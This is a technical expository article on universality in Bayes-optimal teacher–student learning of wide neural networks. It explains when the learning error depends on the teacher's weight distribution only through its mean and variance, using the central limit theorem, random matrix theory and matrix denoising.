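# Universality in high-dimensional learning: why results can depend only on the mean and variance of the weights

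## Learning from a teacher network with random weights

In probability theory and statistical physics, universality means that the behaviour of a large system does not depend on most details of its parts. The best-known example is the central limit theorem, under which a suitably scaled sum of many independent random numbers follows the Gaussian bell curve, whatever finite-variance distribution the numbers come from. Something similar happens in some mathematical models of machine learning in which a neural network learns from examples labelled by another network with random weights. Up to a certain amount of data, the lowest error that any learning method can reach depends on the distribution of those weights only through its mean and variance.

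Statistical physicists have used this teacher–student setting for decades. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, trace it to work by Gardner and Derrida in 1989. With a teacher, unlike with real data, theorists know exactly how the labels were generated, so they can calculate the lowest possible error and compare practical algorithms with it.

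### The model and the claim

The teacher takes an input x with d components, passes it through k hidden units and returns one number:

y = vᵀσ(Wx/√d)/√k + √Δ z

Here W is the k × d matrix of inner weights, which connect the inputs to the hidden units, and v is the vector of k readouts, which connect the hidden units to the output. The activation function σ acts on each hidden unit separately. The last term is noise, where z is a standard Gaussian variable and Δ is the noise variance. The inputs are also Gaussian, with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing by √d and √k keeps the hidden units and the output of order one as the network grows. Each inner weight is drawn independently from P_W, the weight distribution or prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The readouts come from a separate distribution, P_v, with second moment 1.

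The student is a network of the same shape. It receives n labelled examples, and it has the activation, the noise level and both distributions, but not the weights that the teacher actually drew. Write f_W(x) for the noiseless output of a network with inner weights W, and treat the readouts as known for the moment. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate W in the light of the data:

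P(W | data) ∝ P_W(W) × ∏ exp(−(y_μ − f_W(x_μ))²/2Δ)

The product runs over the n examples, and each badly fitted label lowers a candidate's probability. For a new input, the best prediction under squared error is the average of f_W(x) over this posterior. The error of that prediction, averaged over teachers, training sets and new inputs, is the Bayes-optimal error. No method can achieve a lower average error, however much computation it uses. No student can predict the noise in a new label, so the figures below leave out the Δ that this noise adds to the error. A learning curve plots the error against the number of examples.

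A student that picks one W at random from the posterior has exactly twice the mean squared error of the Bayes-optimal student, which averages its output over the posterior. Given the data, the teacher's weights are distributed like a random draw from the posterior, so the student's output and the teacher's are two independent draws from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, whereas the Bayes-optimal student's error is just the variance, because its output is the mean.

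The claim concerns the limit in which d, k and n grow without bound while the width ratio γ = k/d and the sample rate α = n/d² stay fixed. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, find a threshold α_sp below which the limiting error is the same for every P_W with mean 0 and variance 1. Above it, individual hidden units of the student align with individual hidden units of the teacher, and the limiting error depends on P_W. The threshold also varies with P_W, so the learning curves for two weight distributions coincide only up to the smaller of their thresholds.

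This result is not a theorem, because Barbier and colleagues derived it with the replica method, a powerful but non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. They also compared it with simulations. Maillard and colleagues had already expected the same for networks with the activation σ(x) = x², under mild conditions on the moments of the weights.

### Three weight distributions with the same mean and variance

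Three distributions serve as test cases: the standard Gaussian; the Rademacher distribution, which takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability; and a lopsided distribution, which takes the value √3 with probability 1/4 and −1/√3 with probability 3/4. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, used the lopsided distribution alongside the Rademacher distribution in simulations of a related problem, recovering a large matrix from a noisy copy.

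The lopsided distribution has mean √3/4 − 3/(4√3) = 0 and variance 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, like the other two. The higher moments differ:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Third moment | Fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rademacher | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lopsided | 0 | 1 | 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 |

The third moment measures asymmetry, and the fourth measures the influence of extreme values. The difference between the distributions is larger than the table suggests, because weights known to be ±1 leave the student only 2^(kd) candidates, while Gaussian weights fill a continuum. Under universality, knowing that the weights are ±1 does not help the student below the threshold, at least to leading order in the size of the network, even though the shorter list of candidates would be expected to help.

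### Two data scales

If d = 200 and k = 100, then γ = 0.5 and the teacher has 20,000 inner weights and 100 readouts. With n proportional to d, the student trains on hundreds of examples, far fewer than the number of weights. With n proportional to d², it trains on tens of thousands, which is comparable to the number of weights.

When n is proportional to d, ordinary linear regression already reaches the Bayes-optimal error, so no network can do better, a result Maillard and colleagues cite from Cui and co-workers (2023). Improving on linear regression requires n proportional to d². For the activation σ(x) = x² without noise, Maillard and colleagues calculate that the error falls to exactly zero once α exceeds γ − γ²/2 when γ ≤ 1, or 1/2 for wider networks. This threshold agrees with a count of free parameters. Such a network depends on its weights only through a symmetric d × d matrix of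 rank k, which has kd − k(k−1)/2 free parameters. In the example, that is 15,050, or 0.376 d², compared with 0.375 d² from the formula.

The width must also grow with the input dimension. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, place this regime between the better-studied cases of networks with a fixed number of hidden units, which can express only simple functions, and networks far wider than their input, whose inner weights barely move during training.

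The same counting justifies treating the readouts as known. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument for readouts with discrete values. The entropy of k such readouts is at most of order k, so the data can reveal at most that much information about them. With n proportional to d², this is of order 1/d per example, which vanishes in the limit. The Bayes-optimal error is therefore the same whether the student has to learn the readouts or is given them.

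### Splitting the network into a linear, a quadratic and a higher part

Why the data scale decides what a student can learn becomes visible when one expands the activation in Hermite polynomials. These are He₀(x) = 1, He₁(x) = x, He₂(x) = x² − 1, He₃(x) = x³ − 3x and so on. For a standard Gaussian z, the average of He_ℓ(z)He_m(z) is zero unless ℓ = m, in which case it is ℓ!. A function of a Gaussian variable therefore splits into uncorrelated pieces:

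σ(x) = μ₀ + μ₁x + (μ₂/2)(x² − 1) + (μ₃/6)(x³ − 3x) + …

where each coefficient μ_ℓ is the average of σ(z)He_ℓ(z).

In the teacher, hidden unit i receives h_i = w_i·x/√d, where w_i is row i of W. For a large network h_i is close to a standard Gaussian, because the squared length of w_i divided by d tends to the variance of the weights, which is 1. Putting h_i into the expansion and summing over hidden units with readouts v_i gives, apart from a constant,

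f_W(x) = (μ₁/√d)(vᵀW/√k)x + (μ₂/2d) Tr[(Wᵀdiag(v)W/√k)(xxᵀ − I)] + …

The linear term depends on the weights only through vᵀW, a list of d numbers. The quadratic term depends on them only through the symmetric matrix Wᵀdiag(v)W, which has about d²/2 distinct entries. Each higher term contains a tensor with d³ or more entries, built from the same W.

This explains the two data scales. With n proportional to d, there are only enough examples to estimate d numbers, so the student can learn only the linear term. With n proportional to d², the student learns the linear term perfectly and the quadratic term in part. The higher terms then act as additional noise, unless the student has begun to recover the individual rows of W.

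For the ReLU activation, σ(x) = max(0, x), the coefficients are μ₁ = 1/2, μ₂ = 1/√(2π), μ₃ = 0 and μ₄ = −1/√(2π). If the readouts have mean zero, the variance of the teacher's noiseless output is about 0.341, which is also the error of a student without data. The linear term contributes 0.250 of this variance, the quadratic term 0.080 and all the others together 0.011. Once n is much larger than d, the error falls to 0.091, which is where the learning curve on the d² scale begins. Learning the quadratic term perfectly as well would reduce the error to 0.011.

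The expansion also gives a first reason to expect universality. Every entry of vᵀW, and every off-diagonal entry of Wᵀdiag(v)W, is a sum of k independent terms, one for each hidden unit. The distribution of a single weight therefore affects the first two orders only through sums over many units, which is the setting of the central limit theorem. This is nearly a full argument for the d entries of vᵀW. The matrix is harder because its roughly d²/2 entries come from only kd weights and cannot all be independent of one another.

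### Mutual information and mean-square error

Much of the evidence concerns mutual information rather than error directly. The mutual information between the weights and the data measures how much, on average, learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For labels with Gaussian noise, it equals the entropy of the labels minus the entropy of the noise. The minimum mean-square error (MMSE) of an unknown quantity is the lowest average squared error that any estimate of it can achieve, and the posterior average attains this minimum. The Bayes-optimal error defined above is the MMSE of the teacher's output on a new input.

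The simplest example is a single weight w observed as √λ w + ξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. If w is Gaussian, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + λ) and the MMSE is 1/(1 + λ), so the derivative of the mutual information with respect to λ is half the MMSE. This I-MMSE relation holds for every distribution of w. It also holds for symmetric matrices, with 1/4 in place of 1/2 because each off-diagonal entry appears twice. Since the mutual information is zero at λ = 0, two weight distributions have the same information curve up to some λ if and only if they have the same error curve up to that λ.

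For the network, the sample rate α acts as the signal strength. The mutual information per inner weight is −(α/γ)[f + ½ ln(2πeΔ)], where the free entropy f is the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, per example. Physicists have long experience in calculating such quantities, which is why the replica method is used here.

Universality fails for a single weight. At λ = 1, the MMSE is 0.50 for a Gaussian weight and about 0.45 for a Rademacher weight, because knowing that the weight is ±1 improves the estimate. If this advantage disappears in a large network, the reason must be that the data depend on the weights only through combinations of very many of them.

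### What the claim leaves out

Universality applies only to the inner weights. We can expect two teachers to have the same learning curve only if they also share a readout distribution, the Hermite coefficients of the activation, and the noise level Δ. The readout distribution enters the quadratic term directly. If all readouts equal 1, the matrix Wᵀdiag(v)W has no negative eigenvalues, while readouts of both signs give it eigenvalues of both signs, which changes the student's estimation problem. An odd activation such as tanh has μ₂ = 0, so the quadratic term is absent, and in the calculations of Barbier and colleagues the error stays flat on the d² scale until specialisation begins. The noise level also shifts the curve.

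Gaussian equivalence is a separate claim that is also called universality. It applies when a linear predictor is fitted to fixed nonlinear functions of the input, called features. The claim is that training and test errors stay the same if Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance replace the features. In the teacher–student claim, the inputs are already Gaussian, and the distribution of the teacher's weights changes instead.

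Neither claim implies the other, and they hold under different conditions. Earlier work established Gaussian equivalence for features from a network with frozen random inner weights when the number of features and the number of examples are both proportional to d. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fail when both are proportional to d². For example, if the labels depend on a single direction of the input, the fitted predictor keeps a noticeably non-Gaussian component along that direction. The Gaussian substitute then gives the wrong error if either the training loss or the test loss is not squared error. Wen and colleagues fix this by keeping a small number of non-Gaussian features and replacing the rest with Gaussian ones, and they prove that this gives the correct errors for a large class of targets.

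## With data proportional to the input dimension, the central limit theorem suffices

When n is proportional to d, the student can learn only the teacher's linear term, which depends on the inner weights through d sums. Write

u_j = (vᵀW)_j/√k = (v₁W₁ⱼ + v₂W₂ⱼ + … + v_kW_kj)/√k

for the coefficient of input component j, so that the linear term is μ₁u·x/√d.

### How close the sums are to Gaussian

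With the readouts fixed, each u_j is a sum of k independent terms. The d coefficients u_j are independent of one another because each uses a different column of W. Each has mean 0 and a variance that tends to 1. By the central limit theorem, each coefficient becomes Gaussian as k grows, for any weight distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, provided that no small group of readouts dominates the sum. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) makes the same argument in a remark, using binary inner weights as an example.

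The remaining departure from a Gaussian is small at realistic widths. Excess kurtosis is the fourth moment of a unit-variance variable minus 3, so it is zero for a Gaussian. If every readout is +1 or −1, the excess kurtosis of u_j is (E w⁴ − 3)/k. For ±1 weights, this is −2 for a single weight but only −0.02 for the sum at k = 100. Gaussian readouts roughly triple this, to −0.06, because they give some hidden units more influence than others. Asymmetry shrinks more slowly, as 1/√k. With the lopsided distribution and all readouts equal to 1, the third moment of u_j is 1.15/√k, or about 0.12 at k = 100.

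The effect on what the student can learn is even smaller, because the information in a noisy observation of u_j changes only with the squares of these numbers. At the noise level of the example below, a Gaussian coefficient gives about 0.40 nats of information (one bit is 0.69 nats). The ±1 weights reduce this by about 10⁻⁶ nats and the lopsided weights by about 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

### The rest of the network acts as noise

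The quadratic and higher Hermite terms still contribute to every label. Their variance does not depend on the weight distribution either, because each hidden unit's input tends to a standard Gaussian in all the cases considered here. For readouts with mean zero, the total variance of the higher terms is E σ(z)² − μ₀² − μ₁². Readouts with a non-zero mean add a term proportional to |x|² − d, which the student can compute from the input and subtract.

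Counting information suggests that even a student who knows that the weights are ±1 can't learn the higher terms. A label with signal variance 0.341 and noise variance Δ carries at most ½ ln(1 + 0.341/Δ) nats about the weights. With Δ = 0.01 that is 1.8 nats per label, so 200 labels carry at most 356 nats. For d = 200 and k = 100, the 20,000 binary weights have an entropy of 13,863 nats. The labels can therefore remove less than 3% of the uncertainty about the weights, and this share shrinks as 1/k as the network grows with n/d fixed. This isn't a proof, because that small amount of information might in principle be just what matters for prediction.

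The argument needs some label noise. A noiseless label is a real number of unlimited precision, and a student who knew that the weights were ±1 could in principle use that precision to identify them from very few examples. So "without label noise" has to mean that the network size goes to infinity first and Δ then goes to zero.

### One learning curve, worked out

These two simplifications turn the task into linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the coefficients. For the centred ReLU, max(0, x) − 1/√(2π), with Δ going to zero in the sense just described, the linear signal has variance 0.25 and the higher terms, now the effective noise, have variance 0.091, as in the earlier breakdown of the ReLU.

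Dividing the labels by μ₁ = 1/2 gives coefficients of unit variance and a noise variance of 0.091/0.25 = 0.363. Let m be the remaining mean squared error per coefficient, which is 1 before any data arrive. To estimate one coefficient, the student subtracts its predictions for all the others, and the errors in those predictions add m to the noise. Each example measures the coefficient with an average squared strength of 1/d. All n examples together therefore give a signal-to-noise ratio of (n/d)/(0.363 + m). For a Gaussian variable observed at signal-to-noise ratio λ, the error is 1/(1 + λ), so

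m = 1/(1 + (n/d)/(0.363 + m))

At n = d this reduces to m² + 0.363m − 0.363 = 0, whose positive solution is m = 0.448. The error on a new input is then 0.25 × 0.448 + 0.091 = 0.203. Other values of n/d follow in the same way:

| n/d | Remaining error per coefficient, m | Error on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.341 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
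| 10 | 0.039 | 0.101 |

The error approaches its floor of 0.091. The width ratio γ does not appear in the calculation at all.

Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior average is the same as ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty proportional to the squared length of the coefficient vector. The best penalty strength equals the noise-to-signal ratio, here 0.363. A student can therefore reach the Bayes-optimal error without a hidden layer or knowledge of the weight distribution, as long as it tunes the penalty strength.

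### The conjecture for deep networks

Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, extended this picture to any fixed number of hidden layers. In their setting the number of examples, the input dimension and all the widths grow in proportion, and the inputs are Gaussian but may be correlated. They assume that all weights are Gaussian "for simplicity and definiteness" and leave open which other weight distributions would give the same result.

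The calculation uses the replica method and rests on two conjectures. The first, a form of Gaussian equivalence, is that when several networks drawn from the posterior receive the same random input, their outputs are jointly Gaussian, with the covariance obtained by replacing each layer with a linear layer plus independent noise. The second is that the student does not specialise, meaning that the overlap between any row of the student's weight matrix and any row of the teacher's is at most of order 1/√d, as for two unrelated random rows.

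By existing theorems, typical random weight matrices give Gaussian outputs. The same should hold for a learned network, because weights drawn from the posterior have the same distribution as the teacher's and are therefore also typical.

If both conjectures hold, a deep teacher has the same Bayes-optimal error as a noisy linear teacher. Each layer adds noise, which later layers pass on. For example, with the smooth odd activation erf(x), unit-variance weights and one hidden layer, the linear signal has variance 0.424 and the effective noise 0.040, a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.095. A second hidden layer reduces the signal variance to 0.280 and leaves the noise at 0.040, so the ratio rises to 0.142. At n = d, the error per coefficient rises from 0.26 to 0.31.

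The 2023 paper's equation for the overlap has an extra factor of ½, which looks like a misprint. With that factor, the error would stay well above the noise floor even with unlimited data, contradicting the paper's own ridge regression formulas.

Cui and colleagues compared the formula with several simulations. For one hidden layer with the centred ReLU, d = 1,000 and k = d, they sampled the posterior with a Gibbs sampler, which redraws groups of variables in turn. They discarded the first 15,000 iterations, averaged over the next 15,000, and found good agreement across 20 teachers. For teachers with tanh(2x) activation, d = 500 and one or two hidden layers of width 700, tuned ridge regression matched the predicted optimal curve. A network of width 1,500, trained end to end by gradient descent, did not perform better.

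Kernel regression, which fits a linear model in a fixed and typically infinite set of nonlinear features, is also optimal with the right penalty. That penalty can be negative. It was about −0.24 in one case, because the kernel's nonlinear part already regularised the fit more than the target required. Classification methods only approximately reach the optimal error, with logistic regression coming within about 10⁻⁴ and ridge classification within about 10⁻³.

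These tests support the reduction to a linear model. They are weaker evidence for universality, since every teacher had Gaussian weights.

### What has a proof

Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, proved the reduction for one hidden layer. The student has to learn both the inner weights and the readouts, which are all Gaussian. The proof requires an odd, smooth activation with bounded derivatives. It also requires a bounded function on the output, which formally excludes the plain regression model used here.

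The method is interpolation. One defines a family of teachers indexed by t between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the labels come from the network and at t = 1 from the noisy linear model, while intermediate values mix the two. If the free entropy barely changes with t, the two ends must have nearly the same free entropy. The proof bounds the difference by a constant times

√[(1 + n/d)(n/k + n/d^(3/2) + 1/√d)]

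The term n/k is the obstacle. With n proportional to d, the bound vanishes only if the hidden layer is much wider than the number of examples. If instead k is proportional to d, the bound vanishes only when n is much smaller than d, which is too little data to learn much of even the linear term. Camilli and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the equivalence held in the fully proportional regime of the conjecture.

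Two years later Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, closed this gap. Their theorem removes one hidden layer at a time. A network with L layers has nearly the same mutual information per example as a network with L − 1 layers, a rescaled signal and some additional Gaussian noise. Repeating the step leaves a linear model with the signal and noise that the replica calculation had predicted. If d_m is the smallest of the input dimension and the layer widths, the error in each step is at most a constant times

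(1 + √(n/d_m) + n/d_m)/√d_m

When all sizes grow in proportion, this shrinks as 1/√d. It also vanishes for larger data sets, as long as n is much smaller than d_m^(3/2). The assumptions now allow plain regression, but the activation must still be odd and all weights must still be Gaussian.

The theorem equates the optimal errors of two separate problems, each with its own teacher and data set. It does not imply that a linear method trained on the network's labels reaches the optimum. The evidence for that comes from a separate ridge regression calculation and simulations by Cui and colleagues.

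At this data scale, the reduction to a linear model has been proved for Gaussian weights and odd activations. Independence from the weight distribution rests on the central-limit argument above, which seems hard to doubt for a fixed positive Δ because the coefficients are exactly independent sums. But a full proof for ±1 weights would also have to show that the student can't exploit the discreteness of the weights in the higher terms, and neither theorem covers this.

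### The same limit in infinitely wide networks

A better-known result applies the central limit theorem in a different regime, where all the weights are random and the widths grow while the input dimension and the number of inputs stay fixed. The outputs then converge to a Gaussian process, meaning that in the limit their values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Hanin (2021) proved this in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* for any weight distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and finite higher moments, and credits Neal with the case of one hidden layer. The central limit theorem applies because, given the previous layer, each unit is a sum of many independent terms. The variance of this sum is an average over the previous layer, so it converges to a constant by a law of large numbers.

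Bassetti and De Palma (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, extended this to convolutional networks, assuming only that finitely many moments are finite. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) gives bounds on the distance to the limit that shrink as the inverse square root of the width.

Hanin, like Bassetti and De Palma, makes an exception for the first layer, where each unit adds up only a fixed number of terms. For example, if a ReLU unit has a single input equal to 1, its mean squared output is 1/2 for Gaussian or ±1 weights but 3/4 for the lopsided distribution, so the covariance of the limiting process also differs. The teacher–student model doesn't need this exception because its inputs are Gaussian and their dimension grows. More generally, Golikov and Yang (2022) show in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* that the limit of a wide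 network depends on the distribution of some of its parameter arrays but not others.

These theorems describe networks with random weights at a fixed set of inputs. They do not cover the case where the number of examples grows with the input dimension, so they can't replace the results above.

### Why this regime is a weak test

With d = 200 and k = 100, the student learns about 200 sums of the 20,000 inner weights. A vast number of weight matrices share the same sums, and the data barely distinguish between them. Barbier and colleagues call this weak feature learning, meaning that the student may adapt to the data but its inner weights have zero overlap with the teacher's. Knowing that each weight is ±1 would help most in identifying individual hidden units, which the student doesn't come close to doing in this regime. It is therefore unsurprising that different weight distributions give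 the same results here, and this agreement is little guide to what happens once the data start to constrain W itself.

The theorems also do not cover n proportional to d², because their bound diverges there. For odd activations, the d^(3/2) limit probably comes from the proof, since in the replica calculations the error stays at the linear level until specialisation begins. For the ReLU, however, the reduction to a linear model fails at n proportional to d², where the quadratic term becomes learnable.

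Cui and colleagues saw the change in a small experiment with d = 30 and a teacher with 20 hidden units. With on the order of d² examples, a network of width 30 trained with the Adam optimiser reached an error of about 10⁻⁵. The best kernel method had an error about a thousand times larger, since it can learn at most the quadratic part of the target with this many examples. Ridge regression did even worse.

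## Random matrices whose spectrum sees only two moments

When n is proportional to d², the quadratic term and its matrix Wᵀdiag(v)W begin to matter. The entries of this matrix depend on one another, so the central limit theorem alone is not enough to describe how the whole matrix behaves. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large random matrices, provides part of the description.

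### Why only the variance survives

In the simplest case, every readout equals 1. After rescaling, the matrix is S = WᵀW/k, whose entry S_ij is the average of W_ai W_aj over the k hidden units a. The trace Tr S^p is the sum of the p-th powers of the eigenvalues, so (1/d) E Tr S^p is the p-th moment of the eigenvalue distribution.

For p = 2 the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries. A diagonal entry is an average of k squared weights, and its expected square is 1 + (E w⁴ − 1)/k. An off-diagonal entry has expected square 1/k, and each row contains d − 1 of them. Adding up a row gives

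(1/d) E Tr S² = 1 + d/k + (E w⁴ − 2)/k

With d = 200 and k = 100, this is 3.01 for Gaussian weights, 2.99 for ±1 weights, and 3.003 for the lopsided distribution, against a limit of 3. The fourth moment enters only through the d diagonal entries, and the roughly d² off-diagonal entries outweigh them.

The same counting works for every power. Tr S^p is a sum over closed walks of 2p steps that alternate between inputs and hidden units, and each step between input i and hidden unit a contributes a factor W_ai. The weights are independent with mean zero, so a walk that uses any connection exactly once averages to zero. The remaining walks use at most p different connections, which can join at most p + 1 nodes. When k is proportional to d, the number of walks that visit p + 1 nodes is of order d^(p+1), the same order as the normalising factor d·k^p. Each of these walks uses every connection in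 it exactly twice, so on average it contributes a product of variances, which is 1.

A third or fourth moment can appear only if a walk uses some connection three or more times. Such a walk has at most p − 1 different connections and p nodes, so these walks are fewer by a factor of order d, and their contribution vanishes in the limit. For p = 3 the remaining walks give 1 + 3d/k + (d/k)², which is 11 in the example, whatever the weight distribution.

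The limiting moments are those of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Writing c = d/k, its density is

√((x₊ − x)(x − x₋))/(2πcx), for x between x₋ = (1 − √c)² and x₊ = (1 + √c)²

If c is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are also exactly zero, because S has rank at most k. In the example, 100 of the 200 eigenvalues are zero, and nearly all the others lie between 0.17 and 5.83. The limiting spectral law does not depend on the higher moments of the entries, a property called spectral universality. With unequal readouts, each hidden unit on a walk also contributes a power of its readout, so the limiting law depends on the readout distribution, but still not on the higher moments of the inner weights.

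### Exact and effective rotational invariance

Learning problems with the same eigenvalue distribution may not be equally hard. A student who knows the eigenvalues of S still has to find its eigenvectors, and a weight distribution might make some eigenvectors more likely than others.

A symmetric random matrix M is exactly rotationally invariant if OMOᵀ has the same distribution as M for every orthogonal matrix O (a rotation or reflection of the coordinates). Its eigenvectors then point in uniformly random directions, independently of the eigenvalues. Gaussian weights give S this property because the probability density of W depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Replacing W by WOᵀ turns S into OSOᵀ but leaves that sum unchanged.

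Weights of ±1 break rotational invariance. Every diagonal entry of S is an average of k ones, so it equals exactly 1. If we rotate the first two coordinates by 45 degrees, one of the new diagonal entries is (S₁₁ + S₂₂)/2 + S₁₂ = 1 + S₁₂, and S₁₂ is typically about 0.1 in size when k = 100. Barbier and colleagues note that, among distributions with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, only the Gaussian makes the matrix exactly invariant.

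This violation looks harmless because it concerns only d diagonal entries out of about d²/2. When such matrices are large, their eigenvectors are also spread over all coordinates and approximately uniform in direction. These facts suggest a weaker property that could hold for ±1 weights too. A model has effective rotational invariance if its law is not invariant but its mutual information and optimal error equal those of an invariant model to leading order. Spectral universality makes this property plausible but doesn't imply it, because the optimal error depends on all the information available to the student about the matrix, including that it is a product of factors with ±1 entries.

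### The matrix denoising model

Matrix denoising is the simplest setting in which to test effective invariance. The observer sees

Y = √(λ/N) XXᵀ + Z

where X is an N × M matrix of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise Z is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1 off the diagonal and 2 on it, which makes Z exactly invariant. The task is to estimate XXᵀ, with N and M growing at a fixed rank ratio M/N. Setting X = Wᵀ, N = d and M = k turns XXᵀ into the matrix WᵀW of a network with equal readouts, and the rank ratio into the width ratio γ. The observer of the noisy matrix has an easier problem to analyse than the student, who sees only labels.

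To compute the mutual information, one needs the normalising constant of the posterior, an integral over all candidate matrices x:

∫ dP(x) exp(½√(λ/N) Tr(Y xxᵀ) − (λ/4N) Tr((xxᵀ)²))

The second term in the exponent depends only on the eigenvalues of xxᵀ. The first also depends on how its eigenvectors are oriented relative to those of Y. If the prior is rotationally invariant, the orientation is uniformly random, and the average over orientations is a Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber (HCIZ) integral:

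Z(A, B) = average over rotations O of exp((N/2) Tr(OAOᵀB))

For symmetric A and B, this integral depends only on their eigenvalues. The averaging removes most of the unknowns, since a 200 × 200 symmetric matrix has only 200 eigenvalues but needs 19,900 angles to describe its eigenvectors. The exponent is of order N² while only N variables remain, so a single configuration of eigenvalues dominates the rest of the calculation. The physicist Matytsin found a formula for the large-N limit of the integral, and mathematicians have since proved it.

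A 2 × 2 example shows where the symmetry enters. Let A have eigenvalues a₁ and a₂, and let B be diagonal with entries b₁ and b₂. If θ is the rotation angle, then

Tr(OAOᵀB) = ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂) cos 2θ

If the factor multiplying cos 2θ equals 1, averaging exp(cos 2θ) over all angles gives 1.27. If the prior allowed only eigenvectors along the coordinate axes, cos 2θ would be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average would be 1.54. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, but the normalising constants differ. With the restricted prior, the constant would also change if the eigenvectors of B rotated. For ±1 factors, the eigenvectors are neither exactly uniform nor independent of the eigenvalues, so the integral over x does not reduce to an average over rotations.

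For Gaussian factors the calculation goes through. Let ρ_Y be the limiting density of the eigenvalues of Y/√N. The mutual information per entry of X is then

(N/M)[1/8 + ½ ∫∫ ρ_Y(x) ρ_Y(y) ln|x − y| dx dy]

At λ = 0, ρ_Y is the semicircular density of the noise alone, the double integral is −1/4, and the information is zero. A stronger signal spreads the eigenvalues apart and raises the integral.

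### The rotationally invariant estimator

The estimator that reaches the optimum for Gaussian factors goes back to work by Ledoit and Péché and by Bun, Allez, Bouchaud and Potters. It keeps the eigenvectors of Y and replaces each eigenvalue y of Y/√N by

ξ(y) = (y − 2 ∫ ρ_Y(u)/(y − u) du)/√λ

which estimates an eigenvalue of XXᵀ/N. The integral is a principal value, meaning that it leaves out a vanishing symmetric interval around u = y. It is positive for the largest eigenvalues and negative for the smallest, so the correction pulls both ends of the spectrum inwards and undoes some of the spreading that the noise causes.

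The formula requires only ρ_Y, and free probability, a calculus for sums of large matrices with unrelated eigenvectors, provides it. The function g(z) = ∫ ρ_Y(u)/(z − u) du satisfies

z = 1/g + g + (M/N)√λ/(1 − √λ g)

which is a cubic equation in g. For z = y inside the spectrum, one takes the root with positive imaginary part. Its real part is the integral in the formula for ξ(y), and its imaginary part is πρ_Y(y). The distribution of the factors has dropped out, since the last term comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

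Take M/N = 1/2 and λ = 4. Half of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/N are zero and the rest lie between 0.09 and 2.91. Dividing Y/√N by √λ to put it on the same scale gives eigenvalues from −0.83 to 3.06. The RIE moves them into the range from 0.06 to 2.77. Its limiting error, normalised to equal 1 at λ = 0, is

(N/(λM)) × (1 − (4π²/3) ∫ ρ_Y(y)³ dy)

or 0.249 in this example.

It is optimal because of a symmetry argument, which Semerjian (2024) sets out in detail in *Matrix denoising*. If the signal and the noise are both invariant under rotation, rotating the data must rotate the posterior average in the same way. When Y is diagonal, reversing the sign of one coordinate leaves Y unchanged, so it must also leave the estimate unchanged. But it reverses the sign of the estimate's off-diagonal entries in that row, so those entries must be zero. The estimate is therefore diagonal whenever Y is, and by rotation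 it always has the same eigenvectors as Y.

Only the eigenvalues remain to be chosen. For an eigenvector u of Y, the eigenvalue that minimises the squared error is uᵀ(XXᵀ/N)u, which depends on the unknown signal. As the matrix grows, this quantity converges to a deterministic function ξ of the observed eigenvalue. The RIE therefore matches an estimator that uses the signal, and no other estimator with the eigenvectors of Y can do better.

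The argument assumes that both the signal and the noise are invariant. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise* that the RIE is generally not optimal when the noise entries are independent but non-Gaussian. Their paper treats the rectangular version, with singular values in place of eigenvalues. With ±1 factors and Gaussian noise, the RIE reaches the same limiting error as with Gaussian factors, but it is an open question whether another estimator can do better by exploiting the ±1 values.

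### The best polynomial estimators

Semerjian approached that question by considering only estimators whose entries are polynomials of total degree at most D in the entries of Y. The mean squared error is then a quadratic function of the polynomials' coefficients, so the best coefficients solve a system of linear equations whose entries are moments of Y and the signal.

The number of coefficients in an arbitrary polynomial would grow with N, but symmetry prevents this. Averaging an estimator over all rotations of the problem cannot increase its error, so we only need to consider polynomials that rotate with the data. These are combinations of the matrix powers I, Y, Y², ..., Y^D, multiplied by traces of powers of Y. The traces fluctuate very little when the matrices are large, and Semerjian showed that these small fluctuations carry no useful information in the limit. The best estimator in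 the limit is therefore an ordinary polynomial in the matrix Y, with D + 1 coefficients.

Up to a change of scale, this polynomial is the closest to the RIE's function ξ among all polynomials of degree at most D, with closeness measured by the squared difference averaged over the eigenvalue density. Polynomials can approximate ξ arbitrarily well under this measure, so the best polynomial estimator converges to the RIE as D grows. The proof covers general invariant noise as well as Gaussian noise.

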